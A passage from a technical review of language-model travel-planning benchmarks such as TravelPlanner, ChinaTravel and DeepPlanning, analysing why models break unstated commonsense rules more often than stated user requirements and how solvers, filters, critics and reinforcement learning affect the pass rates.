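|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 32.2 | 51.1 | 54.4 | 56.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32.2 | 32.8 | 29.4 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32.2 | 24.4 | 28.9 | 27.8 | 26.7 |
| Random | 32.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 30.6 | 30.6 |

GPT-4-Turbo's feedback was about as useful as random feedback. It missed real violations and objected to things that weren't wrong, much as models did when they reviewed their own trips in Natural Plan. After the first round of its feedback, a quarter of the plans were worse than before, compared with 1% after feedback from the coded rules. GPT-4-Turbo had trouble checking a long plan against the rules, and missing information can't explain this because the prompt stated every rule.

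Even with accurate feedback, about 40% of plans still broke a commonsense rule after four rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first round. Fixing violations of unstated rules didn't usually break the user's stated requirements, since the share of plans that met all of those requirements (the hard macro rate) rose from 17.8% to 21.7%.

### Constraints that arrive late or compete

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) varied when the model learned about each requirement. For 120 validation requests, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B received the same hard constraints either all at once or over two or three turns of a conversation. The model revised its plan after each turn, with the earlier turns still in its context. The table gives the percentage of plans within budget.

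| When the constraints arrived | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52 | 44 |
| Two turns, budget last | 63 | 67 |
| Two turns, another constraint last | 47 | 45 |

Every conversation stated the budget, but plans met it 16 to 22 percentage points more often when it was the last constraint given than when another constraint was last. Changing only the order of the conversation can therefore make a model break a rule it was told. Pass rates on the other constraints, such as room type, changed much less.

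The effect may occur because a budget that comes last is the most recent instruction, because it arrives when the model has a complete draft whose cost it can add up, or both. Repeating the budget in the final turn, alongside the new constraint, would help to separate these explanations. If the pass rate rose to the level of the budget-last condition, recency would probably be the main reason, because the model would have had a complete draft with or without the reminder.

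In a separate test of 134 requests, Oh and colleagues added a preference that the budget couldn't cover, such as eating a certain cuisine several times "if possible". The right response was to keep to the budget and give up the preference. GPT-4o did this in 10% of cases, and in 59% it satisfied the preference and broke the budget. Llama did so in 5% and 62% of cases, respectively. The models had been told the budget and that the preference was optional, so they failed at weighing one against the other.

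Neither test scores any commonsense rule. They show that a model can break even a stated rule, but not how often the same problem leads a model to repeat a restaurant or plan a stay that is too short.

Newer models still have trouble combining constraints. *WorldTravel* (2026) tests day plans in five European cities, where opening hours, timed tickets and travel times depend on one another. Given this information as text, GPT-5.2 did best of ten models, producing feasible plans for 32.7% of the 150 tasks. People managed 77.9% on a sample of 30 tasks. Structuring the information raised the best model's rate only to 36.7%, so finding the information wasn't the main difficulty. *WorldTravel* also reports that performance drops sharply at around ten constraints. Some decline is inevitable with longer lists, as it was for TravelPlanner's macro pass rates.

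### Does writing one token at a time cause the failures?

Xie and colleagues found that agents lose track of global constraints, which depend on the whole trip. They attribute the low pass rates on the budget and Minimum Nights Stay constraints to the fact that a language model writes one token at a time, so it commits to an outbound flight before it has chosen the hotel, the meals or the flight home. If they are right, models should do worst on rules that require looking ahead, and the chance to revise a complete draft should help most with those rules.

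Minimum Nights Stay is weak evidence for this, because on a three-day trip the model only has to compare two nights with the minimum in the listing. GPT-4-Turbo also followed two other rules that depend on the whole trip almost perfectly. It never repeated an attraction in sole-planning mode and nearly always brought the traveller home. But those rules require less foresight, because the model only has to check what it has already written to avoid repeating an attraction, and a round trip is a familiar pattern.

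The budget is a better test. According to *HiMAP-Travel*, it causes 45% of ReAct's failures. The days of departure and return typically use 40–50% of the money, so a planner that divides the budget evenly between days will misallocate it. But the budget isn't the main obstacle in every travel benchmark. In *RETAIL* (2025), meeting the budget had a correlation of only 0.146 with passing every check, compared with 0.733 for choosing the right type of hotel, a rule that concerns one item at a time. Because a plan must pass every check to succeed, these correlations largely reflect how rarely plans pass each one.

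Oh and colleagues' results fit a weaker version of the explanation. Both models kept to the budget more often when they received it after writing a draft, even though they also wrote the revision one token at a time. Having the whole plan in view may have made up for the lack of foresight.

Poor bookkeeping could also cause overspending. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a version of TravelPlanner that would help to test this, because it reports the remaining budget after every choice. After one flight, it reports that the model has spent $474 of its $1,700 and has $1,226 left. If overspending nearly disappeared with this running total, the problem would have been arithmetic, but if it continued, the model was probably failing to save enough for later. The agent that planned the San Diego trip described earlier had its total and could go back, but it didn't reconsider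 its most expensive choices.

A more direct test would use models that don't write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text at once and refine them over several passes. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (2026) tries them on 216 of Natural Plan's trips, but a separate program first lists every feasible itinerary, and the model can choose only from that list. The model's success can't show whether diffusion models are better at satisfying constraints without such a list. Half of these trips had five or more feasible itineraries, which adds to the doubts about Natural Plan's single reference answers.

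The strict version of the explanation, that a model writing one token at a time can't plan a whole trip, no longer looks tenable. Gemini-3-flash solved 98% of Natural Plan's trips in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, and as far as is publicly known, it also writes one token at a time. Reasoning models can try a route and abandon it before starting the final answer, which removes much of the disadvantage. To measure what remains, researchers could give one model the same requests with its reasoning switched on and off. If Xie and colleagues are right, reasoning should improve the budget pass rate much more than the pass rate on house rules, which the model can check one listing at a time.

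## Systems that search, check or train against the rules

Most of the large gains on TravelPlanner since 2024 have come from systems that combine a language model with a solver, a filter, a checker, a search procedure or extra training. The traveller's request does not state the eight commonsense rules, so each of these systems has to get them from another source.

*HiMAP-Travel* includes a request for one person to travel from St. Petersburg, Florida, to Rockford, Illinois, for three days in March 2022, with a budget of $1,700 as the only hard constraint. The only outbound flight in the sandbox costs $474. Nine of the 13 rooms in Rockford require a stay of more than two nights, which rules them out, and the cheapest of the other four costs $210 a night.

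### Translating the request for a solver

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a language model to translate the request into formal constraints and a solver to find a plan that meets them. Search tools supply the data on flights, rooms, restaurants and attractions.

A simplified version of the method, which is not Hao and colleagues' own code, would handle the Rockford trip like this:

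1. The language model extracts the cities, the dates, the number of travellers and the budget from the request.
2. The search tools return the available flights, rooms and restaurants.
3. The program sets up the unknowns: an outbound flight $f$, a return flight $g$, a room $h$ and a restaurant $r_i$ for each of $k$ meals.
4. The program adds the traveller's one stated requirement:

$$\text{price}(f) + \text{price}(g) + 2\,\text{price}(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{price}(r_i) \le 1700$$

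5. It adds the unstated rules, such as the minimum stay and the ban on repeated restaurants:

$$\text{minimum nights}(h) \le 2, \qquad r_i \ne r_j \ \text{ whenever } i \ne j$$

6. The solver looks for flights, a room and restaurants that make every formula true.

A solver enforces only the formulas it receives. Without the fifth step, it could book one of the nine unsuitable rooms and send the traveller to the same restaurant for every meal. The budget formula comes from the request, but either the programmers or the language model must supply the others.

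The published results suggest that the rules were fixed in advance. *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate rates for this system, and these match whole numbers of plans out of the 180 validation requests. With GPT-4 as the translator, 171 plans passed all eight commonsense checks. The other nine requests passed none, so they probably received no plan. If GPT-4 had generated the rules for each request, it would surely have left one out sometimes, and some plans would have failed just one or two checks.

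Replacing GPT-4 with Mistral-Large lowered the final pass rate from 93.3% to 66.7%. The 53 requests that didn't pass every commonsense check passed only about 5% of those checks overall. Failures with the weaker translator therefore usually left no usable plan, and rarely a plan that broke just one unstated rule.

Solvers can also be slow. Qi and colleagues report an average of 245 seconds per request. In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that solvers need a precise and complete model of the constraints, and that users often have to revise a request several times when no plan can satisfy it.

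### Removing bad options before the model chooses

Another method, used in Jeong and colleagues' State-Centric Decision Process, leaves the choices to the language model but removes the options that would break a rule. In general, the system has the model describe how things should look after its next action, act, and then check the result. On TravelPlanner, however, ordinary code handles most of this process. It fixes the order of decisions, with 11 steps for a three-day trip and 23 for a seven-day one, and checks each result.

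Before each choice, the code keeps only options that are in the sandbox, meet the user's requirements on transport and lodging, don't mix self-driving with flights or taxis, haven't already appeared in the plan, and fit the remaining budget. The model then picks from at most 30 options, listed from cheapest to most expensive. Jeong and colleagues write that any option the model picks is guaranteed to be valid.

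If that were entirely true, nearly every plan would succeed. The table gives the results and the solver's, in percent. The last column gives the average number of failed commonsense checks among requests that failed at least one.

| System | Model | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final | Failures per failed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.9 | 93.3 | 8.0 |
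| Hao and colleagues | Mistral-Large | 72.0 | 70.6 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 7.6 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 95.2 | 61.7 | 97.4 | 93.8 | 61.7 | 1.0 |
| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-4o | 95.6 | 65.6 | 97.4 | 93.9 | 65.6 | 1.0 |

The solver's reported hard macro pass rate of 98.9% with GPT-4 is probably an error. It would mean that 178 plans passed, but the system seems to have delivered only 171.

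More than a third of Jeong and colleagues' plans failed a commonsense check, and almost all of those failed exactly one. The most likely cause is the Minimum Nights Stay rule, which none of the five filters covers. At most about 11 plans can have been incomplete or used invented items, because such plans get no hard-constraint credit and the hard macro pass rates were high. The filters should prevent repeated venues and conflicting transport, and the code itself assigns each day to a city. Jeong and colleagues also report that failures were concentrated in the choice of hotel and the journey home.

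They don't publish a pass rate for each check, so this is an inference. If it is right, the system almost always followed the unstated rules that the programmers coded, and broke the one they left out in roughly a third of its plans. Replacing Gemini-3.1-flash-lite with GPT-4o made a difference of only seven plans. In both runs, the final pass rate equalled the commonsense macro rate, so every plan that followed the unstated rules also met the user's requirements.

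### Checking drafts and searching for better ones

A checker lets the model write a whole plan and then reports what is wrong with it. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose this as a general method, in which the language model suggests plans and separate programs called critics test them. For TravelPlanner, the researchers turned both the hard and the commonsense constraints into critics.

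*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the travel experiment, which used the 180 validation requests in sole-planning mode. If, for example, a draft plan for Rockford breaks a room's three-night minimum, the critic for that rule reports the violation to the model with a request to revise the plan. The cycle can repeat up to ten times. The language model also converts its free-form plans into a structure that the critics can read, which Kambhampati and colleagues say it does reliably.

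The critics' reports improved performance considerably. Kambhampati and colleagues report about six times the baseline performance within ten rounds. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) gives increases of 15.56% for GPT-4o and 20.56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These must be percentage points, because they correspond exactly to 28 and 37 more successful plans out of 180.

Most plans still failed. Qi and colleagues report a final pass rate of 20.0% for LLM-Modulo with GPT-4. The critics had named the violations, so not knowing the rules can't explain the other 80%. In Chen and colleagues' feedback experiment, many violations also went unrepaired despite accurate reports. A model revising a single draft can fix one violation but cause another, or fail to find a cheaper room that meets the remaining conditions.

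Searching more widely removes most of these failures. Mind Evolution, the method in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, scores many candidate plans, keeps promising ones and has the language model combine and refine them into new candidates. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro for the requests that remained unsolved raised the success rate from just over 95% to 100% on the validation set and 99.9% (999 of 1,000 plans) on the test set.

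The evaluation tests each candidate against both the user's requirements and the commonsense constraints, so the search gets its rules from the same kind of source as LLM-Modulo's critics. The two methods used different models, which makes a direct comparison unreliable. But both had access to the rules, so that access is unlikely to explain the difference between 20% and over 95%. The breadth of the search is a better explanation. Success rates fell on longer trips when the model had a single attempt or when the system chose the best of several independent attempts. The decline was less clear with repeated refinement.

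Natural Plan would need its own checker. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* applies the critics to all three Natural Plan tasks, including trip planning. A correct critic for trips has to count a flight day as a day in both cities, so its reports would reveal this convention, which the request doesn't explain.

High scores from solvers, filters, critics and evolutionary search show that current methods can solve TravelPlanner's requests, and that language models can translate a request or repair a draft. They are not evidence that a model would come up with the rules on its own. With Jeong and colleagues' filters, for example, a program picking options at random would avoid repeating restaurants as well as GPT-4o does.

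A company building a travel assistant might not care about this distinction, because the eight rules are the same for every trip and its programmers could write them down once. They would still have trouble with rules they hadn't thought of. The missing filter for minimum stays suggests how easy it is to overlook a rule, even when the benchmark publishes the full list.

### Dividing the trip between agents

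Some systems divide planning into parts to make it easier. Yuan and colleagues' Behavior Forest divides a trip into transport, dining, attractions and accommodation. Each part has a behaviour tree, a branching structure that controls the order of decisions and uses a language model to make them. The trees run in parallel, each handling the constraints that concern only its own part. A separate mechanism checks constraints that affect the whole trip, such as the budget, and reruns the trees if their choices conflict. It also records failed combinations so that the system doesn't try them again.

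In this system, a language model first extracts the constraints from the request, including what Yuan and colleagues call implicit preferences. These could include a pet-friendly room for a traveller who mentions a dog but doesn't ask for one. The model can't easily extract the ban on repeated restaurants, because nothing in the Rockford request implies it. That rule has to come from the design of the trees or the model's choices within them. Yuan and colleagues report a 6.67% improvement over the best earlier method on TravelPlanner, but this single figure doesn't show whether the improvement was in commonsense or hard constraints.

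*HiMAP-Travel* divides the trip by day instead. A coordinator reads the request, chooses the cities and gives each day to a separate planner. All these agents are the same language model with different prompts. The day planners work in parallel and share a monitor, an ordinary program that rejects any choice that would exceed the total budget, repeat a restaurant or attraction, or mix forms of transport. If a day planner can't finish, the coordinator changes the cities or the route and tries again, up to three rounds.

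The programmers also wrote several unstated rules into the prompts. For Rockford, the first-day planner's prompt gives the length of stay as two nights and includes an instruction to reject any room with a longer minimum stay, although the accommodation search has already removed those rooms. The prompt also includes the warning that "mixing transport types FAILS evaluation", which presents the rule as a feature of the test. *HiMAP-Travel* labels a competing system as using hints, but its own prompts contain similar hints, which are hard to reconcile with the leaderboard's ban on direct hints about common sense.

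Some of the guidance concerns what the scoring program will accept. According to this guidance, meals and attractions are optional on travel days, and leaving them out saves money. So the plan for the Rockford traveller, who lands at 17:04, includes a room for the night but no dinner. The first day costs $684, which leaves $1,016 of the budget.

*HiMAP-Travel* reports these results on the 1,000 test and 180 validation requests with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model trained for the task. For comparison, the researchers trained DeepTravel, which plans the days in order, with the same model, requests and tools.

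| System | Set | Commonsense macro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTravel | Test | 60.62 | 60.12 | 43.98 |
| HiMAP-Travel | Test | 67.00 | 66.05 | 52.65 |
| DeepTravel | Validation | 67.64 | 58.61 | 45.56 |
| HiMAP-Travel | Validation | 73.61 | 63.33 | 52.78 |

On the test set, the gap between HiMAP-Travel's macro pass rates for commonsense and hard constraints has almost disappeared. Its division of trips into days can't be the reason, because the gap is just as small for DeepTravel. On the validation set, the commonsense rate is higher than the hard-constraint rate by about 10 points for HiMAP-Travel and 9 for DeepTravel.

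The system's macro rates can be nearly equal even if it handles unstated (commonsense) requirements better than stated (hard) ones, because each plan faces more commonsense checks. If checks were independent, macro rates of 67% and 66% would require it to pass about 95% of commonsense checks but only about 82% of hard ones.

HiMAP-Travel's final pass rate is 52.65%, higher than the 44% expected if success on the two kinds of constraint were independent. The scoring precondition, that a plan must be complete and use only sandbox items, is enough to explain the difference, as it was for GPT-4-Turbo. If about 85% of plans met it, the expected final rate would be about 52%.

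The validation results show the monitor's limited scope. By its own checks, the system found a feasible plan for 176 of the 180 requests, but only 95 plans passed the benchmark. The three commonsense rules that the monitor enforces had pass rates of 99.6% or more. The Minimum Nights Stay rule had a pass rate of only 87.4%, even though it is in the prompt.

Planning each day separately can cause a plan to fail. In one case, separate planners chose different flats in Charlotte for two consecutive nights, and the second flat required a two-night stay when only one night was left. The traveller would also have had to move after one night for no apparent reason. *HiMAP-Travel* attributes such failures to day planners that can't look ahead and proposes adding the number of remaining nights to the shared monitor, which would be one more rule that programmers supply in code.

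The monitor's contribution is less certain because the tables in *HiMAP-Travel* disagree. Removing it lowers the validation final pass rate to 43.2% in one table and 41.2% in another. DeepTravel, which has no such monitor, scores 99.4% for avoiding repeated venues in one comparison, but the failure analysis finds duplicates in 8.7% of its plans. If the 99.4% score is right, training alone can teach a model to follow this rule almost perfectly.

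### Training on the scoring program

Reinforcement learning is the best reply to the objection that someone other than the model always supplies the common sense. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. After training, the model can plan without a checker. The model might still have learned the rules from outside, but people also learn local customs that way when others correct them.

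Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way on TravelPlanner's 45 training requests, in sole-planning mode. The benchmark's own evaluation script provided the reward. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with their method, CARL, which adds a second reward for paying attention to the user's requirements. If $x$ is the full request, $x_{\setminus C}$ is the same request without its constraints and $y$ is the model's plan, the total reward is

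$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{task}}(x,y) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\big]$$

The first term is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The second, weighted by $\alpha = 0.001$, measures how much the model's probabilities change when the constraints are removed from the request. A model that would write the same itinerary whether or not the traveller had ruled out flights gets little reward from the second term.

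The table gives the results on the validation set, in percent. Imitation means training the model to reproduce the human-made plans.

| Qwen3-8B | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.7 | 7.8 | 34.8 | 27.8 | 2.2 |
| Imitation | 77.4 | 25.0 | 24.3 | 14.4 | 8.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.3 | 74.4 | 65.7 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
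| CARL | 97.3 | 81.7 | 73.1 | 59.4 | 56.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning added 120 plans that passed every commonsense check, but only 38 that passed every hard check. Before training, the macro pass rate was 20 points higher for hard constraints than for commonsense ones, but after training it was 25 points lower. The unstated rules therefore seem easier to learn than the stated ones. Qi and colleagues give the same explanation as *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, that only the hard constraints change from trip to trip.

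CARL's extra reward removes only constraints in the user's request, so it can't teach the unstated rules directly. It raised the hard macro rate by a further 10.5 points and the commonsense macro rate by 7.3. Most of what the model learned about the unstated rules must have come from the evaluation script.

During training, the model wrote about 150,000 itineraries for 45 requests, with 512 attempts at each of 300 steps. The reward didn't indicate which rule an itinerary had broken, so the model had to learn by trial and error what successful plans had in common. Prompting GPT-4o, a far larger model, achieved much less. Qi and colleagues report that even a prompt explaining GPT-4o's earlier failures raised its final pass rate only from 7.8% to 11.7%.

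These results weaken the claim that language models can't follow eight unstated rules at once, since a small model does so in about four fifths of its plans after training. But the results don't show why the model broke the rules before training. Qwen3-8B may have lacked the information that TravelPlanner counts a second visit to a restaurant as an error, or it may have had that information but failed to keep track of the restaurant names. Rewarding successful plans would correct either fault.

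### Transfer to rules the model hasn't seen

The validation requests were new to these models, but the plans were checked against the same rules used in training. A model that had learned common sense more broadly should also do better on sensible rules not used in its training.

The closest available test is Qi and colleagues' experiment with TripCraft, a travel benchmark built from real data that adds constraints such as public transport timetables and event dates. They tested the TravelPlanner-trained models on TripCraft's three-day trips without further training.

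| Qwen3-8B | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.8 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 90.1 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 0.2 |
| CARL | 94.8 | 2.9 | 25.7 | 1.1 |

Qi and colleagues emphasise the rise in the hard macro rate and conclude that the model has learned a general way of attending to constraints. The commonsense results are less encouraging, since CARL's macro rate was 81.7% on TravelPlanner but 2.9% on TripCraft, and ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered the micro rate. If TripCraft counts checks as TravelPlanner does, CARL's micro and macro rates can both be right only if each plan faces at least 19 commonsense checks.

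However, TripCraft changes the data as well as adding rules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new rules. A trained model might fail a familiar rule because the timetable is harder to read. Separate pass rates for old and new rules would show how much of the drop comes from each.

*HiMAP-Travel* tests its model on a version of Oh and colleagues' benchmark in which requirements arrive over several turns. The final pass rate was 44.3% with two turns and 37.4% with three. This tests whether the model can revise a plan, but it uses the commonsense rules the model trained on, and the researchers built the model's training conversations from the same 45 TravelPlanner requests.

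A cleaner experiment would reward a model for following seven of the eight commonsense rules, leaving out the rule against repeating restaurants, and measure how often it repeats them before and after training. If it repeated them less often, training on the other rules would have encouraged something more general. If it repeated them more often, perhaps because reusing the cheapest restaurant helps it stay within budget, the model would have learned mainly what the scoring program rewards.

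## Whether the gap recurs in other travel benchmarks

The same gap appears in at least two newer benchmarks, ChinaTravel and DeepPlanning. Language models that write their own itineraries meet all of the user's requirements much more often than they obey all the unstated rules. In ChinaTravel the difference can exceed 60 percentage points, compared with 8 for GPT-4-Turbo in TravelPlanner's sole-planning mode. But most of the unstated rules in these newer benchmarks concern clock times, opening hours and correct prices, and the gap reverses when a program builds the schedule.

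### Twenty-five rules and a timetable

A ChinaTravel request is for a trip of a few days to one of ten Chinese cities. The plan needs a route from each place to the next and a start and end time for every meal and visit, whereas TravelPlanner's rules don't cover the time of day. A program scores each ChinaTravel plan against 25 environmental constraints, which don't depend on the request, and logical constraints, which come from the user.

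Of the 25 environmental constraints, four would fit easily among TravelPlanner's commonsense constraints: the trip must begin and end with a journey between cities, a trip of more than one day needs a hotel, and no restaurant or attraction may appear twice. Six concern the schedule. Attractions and restaurants must be open, meals must fall within set hours (11:00 to 14:00 for lunch), activities need start and end times and must be in order, and the plan must include a route whenever the traveller changes place. The other fifteen test copying and multiplication rather than common sense. Each train, metro route or hotel must exist in the sandbox, its price must match the sandbox price, and the cost must equal the price times the number of tickets, rooms or cars.

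TravelPlanner can express only five kinds of user requirement, but ChinaTravel has a small programming language for combining basic facts about a plan. One short program adds up the cost of all meals and tests whether the total is at most 1,000 yuan. Another looks for the train or flight to Shanghai on the second day and tests whether it arrives before 18:00. The developers can therefore check an unusual request without building a new checker.

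Some of the requests are synthetic, but 1,154 came from people, 154 from student volunteers and 1,000 through a survey company. The questionnaire listed the kinds of constraint the agent could handle and included an example, and the developers removed requests they couldn't verify in the sandbox. The remaining requests are more varied than TravelPlanner's, but they aren't an unrestricted sample of what travellers ask for.

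Many of ChinaTravel's requests only imply what the user wants. "Local cuisine" means Benbang cuisine in Shanghai and Beijing cuisine in Beijing, and a family whose children can't eat spicy food should avoid Sichuan restaurants. In a test where models filled in blanks for cuisines, places or other items implied this way, DeepSeek-V3 got 76% right and GPT-4o 53%. ChinaTravel scores these inferences as part of the user's requirements, so meeting those requirements takes some common sense too.

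### Plans that please the user and break the rules

The table gives results on the 154 requests from students, in percent. LLM-Modulo sends a checker's reports back to the model for up to ten rounds. NeSy Planning and Behavior Forest leave more of the work to programs. Yuan and colleagues reran LLM-Modulo and NeSy Planning, probably with DeepSeek-V3, to compare them with their own method, Behavior Forest.

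| System | Environmental micro | Environmental macro | Logical micro | Logical macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with one example, GPT-4o | 46.3 | 0 | 63.6 | 46.8 | 0 |
| LLM-Modulo, DeepSeek-V3 | 90.2 | 2.6 | 75.9 | 51.2 | 2.6 |
| LLM-Modulo, GPT-4o | 87.2 | 3.2 | 92.9 | 66.2 | 3.2 |
| LLM-Modulo, rerun | 90.6 | 1.3 | 76.4 | 45.5 | 1.3 |
| NeSy Planning, DeepSeek-V3 | 53.2 | 52.5 | 47.0 | 37.6 | 37.0 |
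| NeSy Planning, rerun | 62.9 | 61.0 | 54.3 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Behavior Forest | 90.6 | 80.0 | 93.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |

In all three LLM-Modulo runs, about half to two thirds of the plans met every user requirement, but almost none obeyed all the unstated rules. The final pass rate equals the environmental macro rate in each run, so the few plans that obeyed all the unstated rules also met every user requirement.

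The length of the list explains much of this. On TravelPlanner, LLM-Modulo has a commonsense micro pass rate of 89.2% in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, almost the same as the 90.6% in their ChinaTravel run. Yet the macro rate is 40.6% on TravelPlanner and 1.3% on ChinaTravel. If the checks were independent, the expected macro rates would be

$$0.892^{8} \approx 0.40 \qquad\qquad 0.906^{25} \approx 0.08$$

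Going from 8 checks to 25 would therefore cut the macro rate from 40% to 8% even if the system followed each rule just as often. The TravelPlanner figures come from an earlier publication and probably from a different model, but the two micro rates are so close that this hardly affects the calculation.

The actual rate on ChinaTravel was even lower, with two plans out of 154 passing when 8% would have been about 13. Nearly every plan probably broke some of the same rules. A system that always broke the same two of the 25 rules and no others would have a micro rate of 92% and a macro rate of zero. Journeys within the city are a plausible source of these failures, because the plan has to give the right price, distance and duration for each one. GPT-4o doesn't seem to break the same rules in nearly every plan, since its macro rate of 3.2% is almost exactly what 25 independent checks would produce.

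LLM-Modulo with DeepSeek-V3 delivered a valid plan for only 61.6% of requests, yet its environmental micro rate is 90.2%. Either the undelivered plans earned partial credit or the average excludes them. Micro rates should therefore be compared cautiously with those in TravelPlanner, where a missing plan fails every constraint.

Another part of the gap comes from how ChinaTravel handles wrong prices. Its budget program adds up the costs written in the plan, whereas TravelPlanner's calculates the bill from the database. A model might write 40 yuan for a meal that costs 140, and the trip might fit the budget only because of that mistake. The plan would then fail TravelPlanner's budget check, which is a user requirement. It would pass ChinaTravel's budget check but fail the environmental check on restaurant prices, so the same error widens the gap in ChinaTravel and narrows it in TravelPlanner.

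*ChinaTravel* acknowledges this problem and adds a conditional logical pass rate, which gives credit for user requirements only if the plan passes all 25 environmental checks. On this measure, GPT-4o with LLM-Modulo drops from 92.9% to 2.9%. TravelPlanner's scoring has a similar precondition but requires only two of the eight commonsense checks. If it required all eight, its hard macro pass rate would equal its final pass rate.

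### When a program builds the schedule

*ChinaTravel* introduces NeSy Planning, in which the language model translates the request into the constraint language and ranks the candidate places. A program then adds activities one at a time and backtracks when a constraint fails. With this method, the environmental macro rate is about 15 points higher than the logical one, so the user's requirements become the more common source of failure.

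The reversal is partly due to the program's design. It searches for up to five minutes, and if it can't satisfy every requirement in the translation, it returns a feasible plan that satisfies as many as possible. It therefore drops some of the user's requests before it breaks a rule such as the lunch hours.

Translation is the other difficulty. Supplying a correct translation raised the final pass rate from 37.0% to 45.4% on the students' requests, and from 23.3% to 31.6% on the 1,000 test requests. The models translated familiar combinations of concepts correctly 93% of the time, but unfamiliar combinations only 12% of the time. Unfamiliar combinations made up 84% of the cases, so a system that always accounts for opening hours can still mistranslate most of what people ask for.

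Behavior Forest has the best result, with a final pass rate of 68.8%, and does better on the unstated rules than on the user's requirements. Its macro pass rates on ChinaTravel are lower than its two-stage results on TravelPlanner, by 14 points for unstated rules and 23 points for user requirements. Varied human requests therefore seem to have lowered this system's scores more than the longer list of rules did. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful, because the environmental macro rate of 79.97% doesn't correspond to a whole number of plans out of 154, whereas the rates for the two reruns do.

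### Facts that only a search reveals

A planner may know that visitors can't enter a closed museum and still send them there because it never looked up the opening days. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by adding obstacles that the agent can discover only by calling its tools, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day or a flight with few tickets left. The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English. The agent must search for its own information and write a minute-by-minute schedule with itemised costs.

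The best model, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, received a commonsense score of 88.5% and a personalised score of 83.3% in January 2026. The two scores are calculated differently, so the higher commonsense score doesn't show that the model is better at unstated rules. The commonsense score gives partial credit by dividing 21 checks into eight groups and awarding an eighth of a point for each group that passes completely. The personalised score, which covers the user's requirements, is 1 if the plan meets all of them and 0 otherwise. The commonsense score is therefore close to a micro pass rate, while the personalised score is a macro pass rate.

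The published scores do set limits on the missing commonsense macro rate. DeepPlanning's case accuracy, the equivalent of the final pass rate, was 35.0% for GPT-5.2. The limits used earlier for TravelPlanner apply here too, with $a$ for the commonsense macro rate, $b$ for the personalised score and $f$ for case accuracy:

$$f \le a \le f + 1 - b = 0.350 + 1 - 0.833 = 0.517$$

GPT-5.2 therefore met all the user's requirements in 83% of its plans, but obeyed all the unstated rules in between 35% and 52%. Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning met all the user's requirements in 71% of its plans and obeyed all the unstated rules in at most 52%. The same calculation shows a gap in the same direction for six other model settings and is inconclusive for the remaining models.

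As in ChinaTravel, a rate in this range could result from requiring each plan to pass many checks, since eight independent groups with an 88.5% chance each would all pass in 38% of plans. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models had more trouble detecting limited seats or mismatched opening hours than explicit user requests. DeepPlanning counts opening hours as common sense, so a model that doesn't look them up loses commonsense credit regardless of what it knows about museums in general.

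DeepPlanning also comes close to providing the experiment on reasoning that was missing for TravelPlanner. GPT-5.2's case accuracy was 0.4% with reasoning off and 35.0% at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 6.7% to 22.7%, and its commonsense and personalised scores both rose by about 12 points. Being able to reconsider a plan before answering evidently helps a great deal. Xie and colleagues' explanation predicts that it helps most with rules that need foresight, such as the budget, but we can't tell from these totals whether it does.

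*WorldTravel* uses "hard" for constraints that venues impose. A visit must start at an available entry time, fit the opening hours and last long enough, and the traveller needs time to reach the next place and get through security. The "soft" constraints require calculating the exact cost and choosing the hotel that fits the user's preferences. TravelPlanner uses "hard" differently, so a reader who assumed the two meanings were the same would reverse the direction of the gap.

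GPT-5.2 had the best feasibility rate in the February 2026 tests, 32.7%, but that rate covers only the hard constraints. Its 49 feasible plans satisfied 85.3% of the soft constraints, about the same as people's feasible plans (84.8%). Its weakness was scheduling, though the soft score covers only the tasks it managed to schedule, which were probably easier than the rest.

Infeasible plans in WorldTravel tend to break several constraints at once, because one mistake can cause others. A late start at one museum, for example, can make the traveller miss lunch and then a timed entry in the afternoon. GPT-5.2 broke 21.9% of the hard constraints on average. All of these violations were in the 67.3% of its plans that weren't feasible, so those plans must have broken about a third of their hard constraints (0.219 ÷ 0.673). People's failed plans broke about 29%, so this pattern seems to come from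 the tasks rather than from anything specific to language models.

A long list of constraints reduces the share of feasible plans less here than in ChinaTravel, because failures tend to fall in the same plans. If GPT-5.2 had faced only ten independent constraints with a 78% chance of passing each, 8% of its plans would have been feasible instead of 33%.

GPT-5.2's feasibility rate fell to 19.3% when it had to look up the information in screenshots of booking pages instead of receiving it as text.

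### Needs that depend on the traveller

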